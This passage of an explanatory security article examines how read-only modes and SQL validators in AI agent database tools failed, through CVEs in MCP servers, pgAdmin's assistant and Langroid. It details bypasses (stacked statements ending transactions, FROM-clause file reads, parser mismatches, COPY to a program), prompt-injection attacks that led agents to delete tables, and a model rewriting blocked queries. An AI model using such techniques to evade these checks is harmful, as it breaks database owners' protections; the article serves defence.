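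VulnCheck credits George Chen with the discovery. The finder's report, a copy of which is on GitHub, describes a test of restricted mode against PostgreSQL 16 with a superuser role. The validator rejected a file-reading function in the SELECT list but accepted it in the FROM clause, and PostgreSQL returned the contents of a system file. An attempt to create a table still failed. Restricted mode also ran each query in a read-only transaction, which blocks most changes to stored data but doesn't prevent file reads.

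IONIX's *CVE-2026-85620*, a page from a security company, attributes the flaw to PostgreSQL parsing these functions as `RangeFunction` nodes instead of `FuncCall` nodes. That is slightly inaccurate, because PostgreSQL does create a `FuncCall` for a function in the FROM clause but stores it in a list inside another list. Code that checks only the outer list for nodes will miss it. This may be what went wrong, and if so, the developers could easily have believed that their validator visited the whole tree.

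The cruder text pattern in Langroid 0.64.0 would have caught this call, because it matches `pg_read_file` anywhere in the query, including the FROM clause. A text search covers the whole query without extra work from the developer, but it finds only the spellings its pattern includes. Its coverage is a decent reason to keep one alongside a parse-tree check, despite some false alarms.

Users of Postgres MCP Pro cannot yet fix the flaw by upgrading. VulnCheck published the CVE on September 4, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026). Version 0.3.0 dates from May 16, 2025, according to PyPI's *recent updates for postgres-mcp* (2025), and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) still listed no fixed version on December 2, 2026. OffSeq had no record of the flaw being exploited. IONIX mentions a proposed fix awaiting review in the project's repository. The finder reported the flaw publicly because an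 email to the maintainers had bounced and the project had not turned on GitHub's private reporting.

Until a release arrives, the best protection is a role that cannot call the file functions. The finder and IONIX both advise against using a role with `pg_read_server_files`. Administrators should also check for EXECUTE grants on the functions, as with Langroid.

### A list protects only the parts that the validator compares with it

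Langroid's first filter and Postgres MCP Pro's restricted mode both let `pg_read_file` through. Langroid's filter searched the whole query, but its blocklist didn't include the function. Postgres MCP Pro had an allowlist that correctly left the function out, but it never checked functions in the FROM clause against that list. An allowlist guards against Langroid's mistake, because it blocks any function that isn't listed. But even if Postgres MCP Pro's allowlist had permitted only `sum`, an agent could still have read files through the FROM clause.

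Developers can avoid much of this by using a library to search the parsed query. The examples for pglast show a ready-made "visitor" that goes through a tree and calls the developer's code at each node. A validator built on a visitor can check every function call, while the library handles the search through arrays, rows and nested lists. WeKnora's developers instead had to think of each container in advance.

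It also matters whether a validator accepts or rejects nodes it has no code for. WeKnora's accepted them. If it had rejected them, the same oversight would have made harmless queries with arrays fail, and someone would probably have reported the error. Rejecting unknown nodes makes the tool more annoying to use at first, and again whenever PostgreSQL adds new syntax, but the developers learn about gaps from their users instead of from an attacker.

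Tests can find the remaining gaps. A good test suite would put a harmless function that is missing from the allowlist everywhere a value or table can appear, including inside arrays, rows and the FROM clause, and check that the validator rejects every query. Such a test would have exposed the gap in Postgres MCP Pro before its release. A similar test, with a harmless function temporarily forbidden, would have done the same for WeKnora.

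### When the validator's parser and the database disagree

A validator can inspect every node of a query's parse tree and still be wrong if the database parses the same text differently. This happened in pgAdmin, a popular tool for managing PostgreSQL whose AI assistant can run queries.

The assistant ran the model's SQL in a read-only transaction. An attacker could get around this with stacked statements (several SQL statements sent to the database in one string) if one of them ended the transaction. In version 9.16, pgAdmin's developers therefore used sqlparse, a general-purpose SQL parser for Python, to check that the query was a single statement.

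According to OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), sqlparse and PostgreSQL handled backslashes in quoted text differently. By default, PostgreSQL treats a backslash as an ordinary character, but sqlparse treats a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text. If someone searches for a Windows folder whose path ends in a backslash, PostgreSQL ends the text at the closing quotation mark, while sqlparse includes the mark in the path and keeps reading.

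An attacker could use this difference to make sqlparse treat extra statements as text. The check then counted one SELECT, but PostgreSQL ran several statements, and the read-only transaction no longer protected the database. The attacker did not need to use pgAdmin, because the query could arrive through indirect prompt injection.

pgAdmin's *Version 9.17* (2026) announced the repair on July 30, after a first attempt had failed. The developers wanted PostgreSQL itself to reject stacked statements, which it does when an application sends a query as a prepared statement. The first version of the fix asked the database library to do this, but the library ignored the request under pgAdmin's default settings. The final version changes the setting on the connection that the assistant uses. In a test on PostgreSQL 18, the attack worked with the default setting and failed with the new one.

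Having PostgreSQL count the statements is more reliable than changing sqlparse to handle backslashes, because PostgreSQL also runs them. But this works only for checks that PostgreSQL can perform, such as detecting two statements in one string. It can't enforce an application's own list of approved functions, because PostgreSQL doesn't have that list.

A problem similar to the backslash one also occurred outside AI. According to pgAdmin's August announcement (2026), the same release fixed a data export tool whose check on parentheses misread quoted text, which let an attacker run commands.

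For checks that must happen in the application, the safest choice is a parser made from the database's own code. Docs.rs' *pg_query 6.2.0* describes one that includes parts of the PostgreSQL server's source. The documentation for its Ruby counterpart, on RubyDoc.info, calls this approach "slightly crazy" but "the only reliable way of parsing all valid PostgreSQL queries". Langroid's parser, sqlglot, parses queries for many databases with its own code, so Langroid's users depend on it interpreting queries the same way their database does.

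Even a copy of PostgreSQL's parser can become outdated. The example on RubyDoc.info comes from PostgreSQL 13, six major versions before the current one. If a query uses newer syntax that the copy does not support, the copy normally reports an error. A validator should then reject the query, even though the server might have run it.

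## Why did read-only modes fail to make agents' queries harmless?

Read-only modes failed because they blocked less than their name suggests. Some products only checked how a query began or searched it for forbidden words, so a query could pass and still change data. Others used the stronger protection of a read-only transaction, but in some of these products the query could end the transaction and then do anything the database role allowed. Even if the query stays inside the transaction, only the contents of the database are protected. PostgreSQL still lets a sufficiently privileged role read server files and start programs during a read-only transaction.

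Developers also call a role "read-only" when it has no permission to write. This protection is different because the database checks the role's permissions however the query is worded.

### Queries that begin with SELECT

The simplest read-only mode checks that a query begins with the word SELECT. The `read_query` tool in ExecuteAutomation's MCP server for PostgreSQL and other databases made only this check. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an advisory for CVE-2025-59333, gives two reasons why the check was inadequate.

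One reason is that a SELECT can call functions with side effects, such as PostgreSQL's `pg_terminate_backend`, which closes another database connection. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, used the tool to cut off a long-running query. This doesn't require superuser privileges, because PostgreSQL lets a role close other connections made under the same role. If an agent serves all its users through one role, any of them could interrupt the others.

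The other reason is stacked statements. A semicolon ends a SQL statement, and many database libraries accept a string that contains several:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders; SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers;
```

When a string contains several SQL statements, the database runs them in order, which is useful for a setup script that creates dozens of tables. But a check that looks only at the first word of the string will allow a DELETE that comes after a SELECT.

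The advisory lists every version up to 1.1.0 as affected and names no patched version. Node.js Security's *SQL Injection and Bypassing "Read-Only" Mode in Xata's MCP Server* describes a similar flaw in another company's product.

ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a more careful check with the same weakness. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), ProxySQL's `run_sql_readonly` tool required a query to start with an approved word such as SELECT and also searched the whole query for a list of dangerous words. The list left out several MySQL statements, including those that rename tables, lock them or close connections. The tool would reject any of these statements sent alone, because they don't start with an approved word. But ProxySQL configured its MySQL connections to accept several statements in one query, so an omitted statement could get through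 by following a harmless SELECT.

In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki, who found the flaw, describes a test in which the second statement renamed a table. ProxySQL returned only the first statement's result, so an agent, or a person reading its log, would have seen a successful read. The only sign of trouble was that the next query failed with an error about commands being out of sync.

Turning off stacked statements on those connections would have blocked this attack without changing the list. Sawicki recommends doing that and replacing the text search with a parser that checks every statement. The flaw affects only installations with the MCP feature turned on. OSV gives 3.0.9 as the fixed version, while Sawicki, who tested ProxySQL's separate AI edition, gives 4.0.9.

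### Two more checks that stopped too early

The internet infrastructure company Akamai used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and found weak query checks in two. These two servers connect agents to Apache Doris and Apache Pinot, databases for analysing large amounts of data.

The Doris server verified each user's identity, assigned a clearance level and validated the query before running it. However, the tool took the database name as a separate parameter, and the server put that name in front of the query without checking it. A caller could supply SQL in place of a name. The validator then inspected only the first part of the text, so the rest could contain any command. Apache released a patch for this flaw, CVE-2025-66335, on December 30, 2025.

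StarTree's Pinot server checked only that a query began with SELECT, which did not limit which tables it could read. The larger problem was that anyone who could reach the server over HTTP could use it without logging in, which helps explain why the flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10. Akamai warns of a full takeover of the database, though it most clearly describes a stranger reading all the data. StarTree added a login option in October 2025, but Akamai reports that the weak query check remained in the code.

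### How a query could end its own read-only transaction

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, an example for other developers to learn from, did not inspect the query at all. It relied on PostgreSQL to refuse changes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), published on August 21, 2025, goes through what the server did with each query:

1. Take a connection from a pool of open connections.
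2. Start a read-only transaction.
3. Run the SQL from the tool call.
4. Roll back the transaction, which ends it and undoes any changes.
5. Return the connection to the pool.

This is much better than checking the first word, because PostgreSQL rejects any statement that deletes a table, however the model spells or punctuates it.

The flaw was in step 3, where the library that ran the SQL accepted stacked statements. The model's SQL could therefore include a command to end the transaction, either by committing it (keeping its changes) or by rolling it back. According to begriffs open source's copy of the PostgreSQL manual chapter *Message Flow*, if a string closes the current transaction, PostgreSQL runs the remaining statements in a new one. The new transaction allows writing unless someone has changed the default, so those statements could alter or delete anything the role had permission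 to change. When the server reached step 4, it had nothing left to roll back, and PostgreSQL only issued a warning.

Datadog Security Labs showed that a single chat message, presented as part of a database migration, could lead an agent to delete every table.

A role with few permissions would have prevented that, and Datadog's researchers recommend one in any case. But they also found a problem that such a role doesn't solve. The server reused connections from a pool, so a setting changed by one query stayed in place for the next, even if the next came from a different user. Any role can change the time limit for queries on its own connection. An attacker could lower it to one millisecond, and almost every later query on that connection would fail until the pool discarded it.

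Datadog's patch makes the server send the SQL as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL parses in a separate step before running it. If the text contains more than one statement, PostgreSQL rejects it at the parsing step. According to the manual, this restriction exists because allowing several commands in one prepared statement "would complicate the protocol unduly", so its security value is a side effect. The patched server also closes the connection after each query, which discards any settings the query changed. About a year later, pgAdmin's developers also adopted prepared statements to block multiple statements.

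The repair took months to reach users. Anthropic released the server on November 19, 2024, and a security researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog's team found it independently and sent a report and a patch on April 1, 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, received the patch on April 9 and released it the same day. Anthropic repaired its source code on May 29 and archived the project that day, along with other example servers it considered unready for production.

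But Anthropic had not published the fixed code as an installable package by the time the case study appeared. The flawed version was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week from npm, a library of JavaScript packages, and another 1,000 as a Docker image. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads, so the number of people using the server is unclear, but the downloads show that archiving a project does little to stop people from installing it.

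### What an unbroken read-only transaction still allows

Suppose the query can't end the transaction. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a page of the manual, lists what the database then refuses to run:

- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM, unless they write to a temporary table
- every CREATE, ALTER and DROP command
- TRUNCATE, which empties a table, and COMMENT, which changes an object's description
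- GRANT and REVOKE, which change permissions
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE, if the statement they would run is itself on the list

The manual calls this "a high-level notion of read-only" and notes that it doesn't prevent all writes to disk.

The commands that a read-only transaction blocks all change the database's tables, definitions or permissions. Reading a server file changes none of these, so the transaction allows a SELECT that calls `pg_read_file`. This is why Postgres MCP Pro's read-only transactions did not prevent file reads.

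Of the two forms of COPY, PostgreSQL's read-only mode blocks only COPY FROM, which loads rows into a table. It allows COPY TO, which can run a program and send it rows from a table, because the table stays unchanged. The program might delete files or install software, but the read-only rule covers only changes to the database.

A read-only transaction can block writes that a text check would miss, because its restrictions also apply to the SQL inside stored functions. If a SELECT called a function containing an UPDATE, PostgreSQL would refuse the UPDATE.

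The next table compares the two protections on PostgreSQL. "Allowed" means only that the protection does not stop the query, which may still fail if the role lacks the necessary permission.

| Query | Check for SELECT at the start | Read-only transaction |
|---|---|---|
| An UPDATE | Blocked | Blocked |
| A SELECT that calls a stored function containing an UPDATE | Allowed | Blocked |
| A SELECT with an UPDATE stacked after it | Allowed, if the connection accepts stacked statements | Blocked, unless a statement in between ends the transaction |
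| A SELECT that closes another user's connection | Allowed | Allowed |
| A SELECT that reads a server file | Allowed | Allowed |
| A COPY that sends rows to a program | Blocked | Allowed |

Using both and refusing stacked statements would block four of the six. Blocking the other two requires either a check on function names or a role that can't call those functions.

### Amazon's default read-only mode

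The most serious failure of a read-only mode in 2026 involved an MCP server from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The server turns people's questions into SQL queries and runs them on PostgreSQL, according to its documentation, AWS Labs' *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server*. The server is read-only unless the developer starts it with an option that allows writing.

This mode depended on searching the query's text. The Japanese software blogger kakakakakku (2026), in *Aurora Postgres MCP Server はデフォルトで書き込みクエリや SQL インジェクションパターンを含んだクエリをブロックする*, tried it in March and printed the server's two blocklists, one of 20 keywords, such as INSERT, DROP and VACUUM, and one of 12 patterns that supposedly indicated an attack. The server correctly blocked INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP in the blogger's tests, but neither list included COPY.

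Some of the 12 patterns didn't suit the product. Three matched MySQL features (`LOAD_FILE`, `INTO OUTFILE` and `SLEEP`), although the server works only with PostgreSQL. Others matched signs of classical SQL injection, such as a condition that is always true. An attacker who can type only into a name field needs such a trick to cancel the rest of the developer's query, but a model that writes the whole query doesn't need one. Another pattern blocked `UNION` followed by `SELECT`, an ordinary way to combine two sets of results.

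AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a security bulletin from September 9, reports that the missing entry let an attacker run commands on the database server in the default read-only mode, using a COPY statement that sent output to a program. The attacker needed no account, because the statement could arrive through indirect prompt injection.

The flaw affected only versions before 1.1.7 that connected directly to a customer-managed PostgreSQL server as a superuser or a member of `pg_execute_server_program`. It didn't affect databases that Amazon manages, where customers can't use this form of COPY.

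The attack used a single statement, so the server's pattern for stacked statements didn't catch it. Going by the manual's list, a read-only transaction wouldn't have stopped it either. ExecuteAutomation's crude check would have blocked the COPY statement, because it requires queries to begin with SELECT. Amazon's developers had listed what a read-only query must not contain, but a rule defining which queries were allowed would have excluded COPY even if nobody had thought of it.

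Five days earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) had announced a related flaw in the same component. The blocklist had other gaps too, which attackers could use to change data that the read-only mode should have protected.

HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, an analysis that compares the code before and after the repair, identifies several of these gaps. By then the server blocked SET, the command that changes a setting, but not `set_config`, a function that does the same thing from inside a SELECT. The pattern matched "set" only as a whole word, and such patterns treat an underscore as part of the word. A role with the necessary permission could therefore use `set_config` to change a setting that turns off triggers, functions that run automatically when data changes.

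HOL's further warning, that the function could switch off `row_security` and so defeat the rules on which rows each user may see, is overstated. When this setting is off, PostgreSQL returns an error for a query that the rules would have filtered, instead of revealing the hidden rows.

Version 1.1.7 added `set_config` to the blocked keywords and stopped quoted function names from evading the patterns, a weakness that Langroid's filter shared. It blocked COPY with a program even for developers who had allowed writing. It also blocked the `dblink` functions, which send a query to another database. That database runs the query in its own transaction, so a read-only transaction in the first database wouldn't restrict it.

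HOL dates the release of version 1.1.7 to June 25, ten weeks before the first bulletin. Customers who update routinely already had the fix by then, but those who wait for a security notice ran the old version all summer. During that time, anyone could compare the two releases and work out what had changed.

AWS Labs now tells users to treat the read-only mode as a best-effort measure and "not a security boundary". That describes a blocklist accurately, but many developers will see "read-only" in an error message and never read the security section. Amazon also gave both bypasses CVE numbers, so in practice it treats the mode as a protection that should work.

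The documentation mainly advises connecting under a role with minimal permissions. Its example role also sets `default_transaction_read_only`, which is supposed to "force read-only transactions". The setting doesn't actually force them, because the PostgreSQL manual explains that an individual transaction can override the default. It will catch a model's accidental writes, but protection against hostile SQL comes from the role's limited permissions.

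Two other Amazon products had similar flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that comments inside a statement could defeat the read-only check in the company's MySQL server. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) adds that this could allow reading and writing files. Version 1.0.23 fixed the flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) describes a flaw in the server for DocumentDB, a database that doesn't use SQL. Its queries can be a series of steps, and the server's read-only mode missed two kinds of step that write their results to the database.

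### Could databases offer a stricter read-only mode?

In a PostgreSQL mailing list thread, *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, Arye (2025) proposed making an entire connection read-only in a way that SQL cannot undo. The application opens the connection before the model writes anything, so the model could not remove a restriction set at that point. Bruce Momjian, a longtime PostgreSQL developer, agreed in March 2026 that MCP had made the need more urgent.

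Peter Eisentraut objected that read-only mode is "a transaction property, not an access control system". He argued that if permissions are insufficient, PostgreSQL's developers should improve them. Andres Freund replied that permissions can't meet every need. Administrators sometimes want to stop all writes briefly, he said, such as before a planned shutdown, and would otherwise have to revoke many permissions and then restore them.

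Eisentraut's distinction applies to these failures. Locking the existing read-only mode would have prevented queries from escaping Anthropic's transaction, but it would not have blocked COPY TO. Andrei Lepikhov offered the other developers a small extension that keeps a session read-only until it ends, even for a superuser. It builds on PostgreSQL's existing rules, so it presumably allows COPY TO as well. Jack Bonatakis suggested that the developers first agree on what such a mode should guarantee.

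Google has already built a stricter read-only mode for its managed PostgreSQL service, described in Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions*. An application can lock this mode when it connects, and nobody can then change it until the session ends. Besides ordinary changes to data, the mode blocks maintenance commands such as VACUUM, tables that draw on outside sources, and built-in or compiled functions that may have side effects, including `pg_terminate_backend`. It blocks these functions as a class, and administrators mark the ones to permit, so a dangerous function stays blocked even if nobody thought of it.

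Google's mode also blocks some harmless queries. For example, it rejects functions that customers have written in PostgreSQL's procedural languages, even if they only calculate a discount, until an administrator enables the language. Companies that run PostgreSQL on their own servers, where COPY can start programs, can't use the mode.

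## Why do lists of forbidden functions tend to stay incomplete, and are they still worth having?

Lists of forbidden functions tend to stay incomplete because whoever maintains one has to anticipate every danger, and the dangers change whenever a database gains a feature or a company writes its own function. The lists are still worth having as a backup and an alarm. They stop accidents and copied attacks, and they may catch a query that a mistaken permission would have let through. But where a developer can work out which functions an agent needs, an allowlist of those functions is safer and probably takes less work to maintain.

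### What a blocklist has to get right

A blocklist is safe only if it names every dangerous operation that the agent's role can reach, recognises every way of writing each one, and checks every part of the query. Langroid's first list left out some dangerous operations, its second missed alternative spellings, and WeKnora's validator did not check inside arrays.

These requirements multiply. Suppose a role can reach 40 dangerous functions, the database accepts five ways of writing a call, and a call can appear in ten places in a query. The validator then has to reject 40 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 combinations. A good parser reduces the five spellings to one, and a library that visits every node of the parse tree reduces the ten places to one. The developer still has to identify the 40 functions, because a parser can't determine which functions are dangerous.

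MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE programme, also catalogues the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE-184* covers protections that rely on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. It notes that these lists often include only the best-known bad inputs, and that developers may use one as a quick fix instead of dealing with the root cause. GCVE's *CWE-184*, a page in a public vulnerability database, counted 451 vulnerabilities of this type by September 2026. The true number is higher because people classify similar flaws differently. VulnCheck, for instance, filed the Postgres MCP Pro flaw under incorrect authorisation, which is reasonable because the product's list was correct but its validator failed to apply it everywhere.

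The problem is also old. Christey (2006), in *Blacklist defenses as a breeding ground for vulnerability variants*, described a case very close to Langroid's. Oracle sold a gateway that let web users call procedures stored in a database, with a blocklist meant to exclude dangerous ones. Each time the blocklist changed, the researcher David Litchfield found a new way around it. Christey also imagined a company that blocks hostile scripts in web pages. Its first six patches each stop the latest variant, and the seventh replaces the blocklist with an allowlist. He warned that developers who use blocklists could be "henpecked by attack variants" until they switch to allowlists.

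### Naming every dangerous operation

PostgreSQL keeps a table of all the functions in a database, which begriffs' *pg_proc*, a copy of a page from the manual, describes. It includes procedures and aggregates such as `SUM`. This query counts the built-in entries:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM pg_proc
WHERE pronamespace = 'pg_catalog'::regnamespace;
```

A blocklist lets through anything that isn't on it, so its author has to make a decision about every built-in function. In the mailing list thread *Updated backslash consistency patch* (2009), a PostgreSQL user complained that a listing of functions began with 1,854 built-in ones, and recent releases have more than 3,000. The number of distinct names is lower, because PostgreSQL counts `round`, for example, separately for each type of number it accepts. Many entries are internal functions that people rarely call, but the blocklist's author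 still has to decide about those.

Software testers have a similar problem. *Automated Database Testing via LLM-Synthesized SQL Features* (2025) calls it "impractical" to cover hundreds of features by hand and presents ShQveL, a tool that uses a language model to identify a database's features and test them. Besides bugs that gave wrong results, ShQveL found 16 that made database systems hang, crash or report internal errors. A function that seemed harmless can therefore prove dangerous when someone discovers a bug in it, and no blocklist could have named it beforehand.

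A good starting point for a blocklist is the few dozen sensitive functions that PostgreSQL withholds from ordinary roles by default. These don't include every function that could cause trouble. For example, any role can call `set_config`, which Amazon's developers had to add to their own list.

New database versions can add commands that old blocklists don't cover. The release notes for PostgreSQL 19 (2026) describe a new command, REPACK, which reorganises a table and frees disk space. It replaces CLUSTER and VACUUM FULL, although both still work. The blocklist that kakakakakku found in Amazon's server in March contained CLUSTER and VACUUM but not REPACK. If a company upgraded its database and kept that list, an agent could run the new command but not the old ones. REPACK normally locks the table while it runs, so an agent with permission to run it could make a large table unavailable for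 some time.

An upgrade can also expand what a role can do without adding a function. In version 19, members of `pg_read_all_data` can read large objects, which may include stored documents and images. A blocklist written for an agent with that role may have been adequate under version 18 but not under version 19.

Extensions and custom functions are even harder to blocklist, because they differ from one database to the next. The developers of a general framework such as Langroid can't know that one retailer has a function called `refresh_price_list`, or that it loads a supplier's file from the server.

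Some harm comes from combining operations that are harmless on their own. Suppose an agent is allowed to report total salaries but not individual ones. A user asks for the total in a department of 12 people, which is $720,000, and then for the total without its newest member, which is $655,000. The difference, $65,000, is the newest member's salary. Both queries use only `SUM`, so neither a blocklist nor an allowlist of functions would help.

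### Spellings and hidden SQL

Parsing handles comments, quotation marks and capital letters, but the meaning of a query can also depend on the server's settings. Before version 19, administrators could choose whether PostgreSQL treated a backslash in quoted text as an ordinary character. A validator built for one setting could misread queries on a server that used the other. Version 19 removed the choice, so validators for newer servers have only one behavior to handle.

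A larger difficulty is that some functions accept SQL as text and run it. PostgreSQL, for example, has functions that run a query this way and export the results as XML. In the parse tree, the inner query is only a piece of text, like a customer's name. A validator could try to parse that text too, but the outer query can assemble it while running, after the validator has finished. The blocklist therefore has to forbid every function that runs text as SQL, including any the company wrote itself.

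Views and stored functions hide SQL too, since the submitted query contains only their names.

### Older rules about permission and exclusion

Computer scientists identified the basic weakness of blocklists half a century ago. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among their eight design principles, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and called the opposite approach, which blocklists take, "the wrong psychological base for secure system design".

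They argued that when a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake usually makes it refuse something legitimate, which people soon notice. When a system excludes known dangers instead, a mistake usually makes it allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. This applies to both allowlists and blocklists, and Postgres MCP Pro broke it by not checking functions in the FROM clause.

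In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the firewall designer Marcus Ranum called the habit of listing known dangers "Enumerating Badness". He pointed out that antivirus software of the time recognised about 75,000 viruses, whereas he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. It would have been much easier to list those 30 programs and block everything else.

Ranum's numbers don't apply directly to SQL functions. Most of PostgreSQL's built-in functions are harmless, so a list of the dangerous ones would be shorter than a list of all the safe ones. But an allowlist needs only the safe functions that the agent uses, and for many agents that is a very short list.

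### How allowlists and blocklists fail

The next table shows what happens when something goes wrong with each kind of list.

| What goes wrong | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| The developer overlooks a built-in function | Dangerous calls may pass | Legitimate calls fail |
| An upgrade or extension adds a function | Dangerous calls may pass | Legitimate calls fail |
| The validator doesn't recognise an unusual spelling | Dangerous calls may pass | Legitimate calls fail |
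| The validator skips part of the query | Dangerous calls may pass | Dangerous calls may pass |
| Someone finds a bug in a function the agent uses | Dangerous calls may pass | Dangerous calls may pass |
| An attacker combines harmless functions | Harm is possible | Harm is possible |

An allowlist isn't a complete defence either, as the last three rows show, but it reduces the danger from bugs because an attacker can reach far fewer functions.

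Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice a wrongful refusal quickly, but this is less certain with a SQL agent. The model reads the error and tries another query, and the user may never see the error. Suppose a manager asks for the typical order value, and the allowlist lacks the function that calculates a median. For orders of $20, $25, $30, $35 and $890, the median is $30, but if the model uses the average instead, it will report $200. The manager gets a misleading answer and no error message, so developers should log refusals and review them.

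Blocklists and allowlists also need to match names differently. Langroid's repaired validator ignores capitalization and schemas, which is sensible for a blocklist because it catches more. But if an allowlist did the same and included `round`, it would also accept a custom function named `round` in another schema, whatever that function did. An allowlist should therefore check a function's schema as well as its name.

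### An allowlist for a sales agent

Suppose a retailer wants an agent that answers questions about orders. The developer parses a few months of analysts' queries, lists the functions they use, and finds that 22 are enough.

| Purpose | Functions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and averages | `sum`, `count`, `avg`, `min`, `max` | 5 |
| Dates | `date_trunc`, `extract`, `age`, `now`, `to_char` | 5 |
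| Numbers | `round`, `abs`, `floor`, `ceil` | 4 |
| Text | `lower`, `upper`, `btrim`, `length` | 4 |
| Ranking and comparing rows | `rank`, `row_number`, `lag` | 3 |
| Filling in months without sales | `generate_series` | 1 |

The 22 functions are less than 1% of PostgreSQL's built-in functions, and none of them reads files, starts programs or runs text as SQL. The agent still needs a time limit on its queries, because `generate_series` can produce billions of rows.

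The allowlist has to contain the function names the parser produces, which aren't always the ones people write. It includes `btrim` because PostgreSQL's parser converts TRIM, the usual way to remove spaces from the ends of a text, into a call to `btrim`. These internal names can change. Before version 14, the parser turned EXTRACT, which gets the month or year from a date, into a call to `date_part`. After an upgrade to version 14, an allowlist with only the old name would have blocked many questions about months, but the analysts would probably have complained the same day.

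Maintaining an allowlist mostly means adding functions that the developer didn't foresee, such as one that calculates medians. If ten of these come up in the first year, and each takes half an hour to look up, test and release, the additions take five hours. Rerunning a set of typical questions after the yearly PostgreSQL upgrade might take another three, for a total of about one working day. To maintain a blocklist properly, the developer would have to review every new function in each PostgreSQL release, every extension and every function that a colleague writes, whether or not the agent needs any of them.

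An allowlist is much less practical for an agent with a less predictable job. A delivery company that analyses routes may use PostGIS, an extension with hundreds of functions for working with maps, and a framework's developers don't know what their customers will ask. When executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for an allowlist, he replied that a chief technology officer should know what the company's technology does. That is a fair reply to a company that runs its own sales agent but less fair to Langroid's developers, although they could offer a short allowlist as the default and let customers extend it.

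People may also respond to frequent refusals by permitting a whole extension or turning the validator off, which would undo most of the benefit. PostgreSQL's developers recently decided that an allowlist was worth some inconvenience. Output plugins are libraries that format a stream of database changes for other programs. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 15.19, the server now allows only the output plugins named in a new setting, and administrators may have to adjust their configuration after the update.

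A validator could also take a middle course between the two kinds of list by rejecting every function that PostgreSQL labels volatile. PostgreSQL labels each function volatile, stable or immutable, and those that change data or have other side effects are supposed to be volatile. The rule would block `pg_read_file`, and it would block new custom functions by default, since they count as volatile unless their author chooses another label. But PostgreSQL mostly doesn't check the author's choice, because the labels are meant to help it run queries faster. The rule would also block a few harmless functions, such as the one that produces random numbers.

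### What blocklists are good for

Blocklists are good at preventing accidents. A model that misinterprets a request to "clean up" some old orders may write an undisguised DELETE, which even a crude list will stop. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of computer systems whose controls only prevented mistakes. They thought such controls could make it likely that any breach was deliberate, but that it would be wrong to call them security.

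A blocklist also stops people who copy a published attack without changing it. MITRE notes that common forms of an attack may fail against an incomplete list while minor variations succeed. Producing variations once took some skill, but now an attacker can ask a language model for them. The SQL agent may even produce them itself. In kakakakakku's test, Amazon's server rejected a query with an error that it contained "risky injection patterns". A model already following an attacker's instructions may respond to such an error by rewriting the query.

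Blocklists may be most useful for raising alerts, the one use MITRE recommends. A sales agent has no reason to read a server file, so any attempt is a strong sign that something is wrong. The application can end the session and notify someone before the attacker finds a variation that works. This requires a short list of functions the agent would never need. Amazon's server also blocked ordinary uses of `UNION`, and people would soon learn to ignore alerts about those.

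An allowlist can produce alerts too. In 1994, Ranum wrote software to search a firewall's logs for trouble. The first version looked for known signs of trouble. The second discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest, and it detected problems he would never have thought to look for. A developer could use both methods, with an urgent alert for file functions and a daily summary of other functions not on the allowlist.

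Another argument for blocklists is that an application's author often can't set the permissions in a customer's database. Langroid's developers can't stop a customer from connecting as a superuser, but they can reject dangerous queries in their own code. This is a good reason to include a validator but a weaker reason to choose a blocklist, since the same validator could apply an allowlist. A blocklist's advantage is that it rarely interferes with customers whose needs the developers can't predict.

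A blocklist can also make up for a mistake in the database role's permissions. An administrator might grant the agent's role permission to read files during a migration and forget to remove it afterwards. Until someone notices, the blocklist may be the only protection. AWS recommends combining a blocklist with a role that has few permissions, so that the role limits the damage if a query gets past the list.

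Even critics of blocklists accept some uses. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a blog post about Ranum's essay, describes them as acceptable "in helper roles for spot fixes" but "fatally flawed" as the main defence. For example, if researchers announce a bug in one PostgreSQL function, a developer can block that function immediately and upgrade the database later.

### When a blocklist misleads people

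A blocklist does harm if it persuades people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The name of a setting can have this effect. Langroid's `allow_dangerous_operations` is false by default, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the agent can't do anything dangerous. If the developer then connects the agent to the database as a superuser, it is less safe than an agent with no validator and an ordinary role.

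A lack of alerts can also mislead people. A blocklist records only the attempts it stops, so an attack that uses an unlisted function produces no alert. An empty log may therefore mean that nobody has attacked the agent or that somebody has succeeded. The application has to log the queries it accepts as well, so that people can tell which happened.

Adding one more name to a blocklist closes only one gap, so a series of patches can look like progress towards a complete list when it isn't. Some patches do make progress, as Langroid's move to the parse tree did. Ranum considered a constant need for updates a symptom of the underlying mistake, because it means that what the defenders don't know can hurt them.

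Developers can check whether they depend too heavily on a blocklist by asking what could happen if the agent ran for a day without it. If the worst likely result is a few deleted rows that they could restore from a backup, the list is an extra precaution. If a stranger could take over the server, the list is the main defence, and the agent's role has too many permissions.

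## What can database permissions and isolation prevent when a filter fails?

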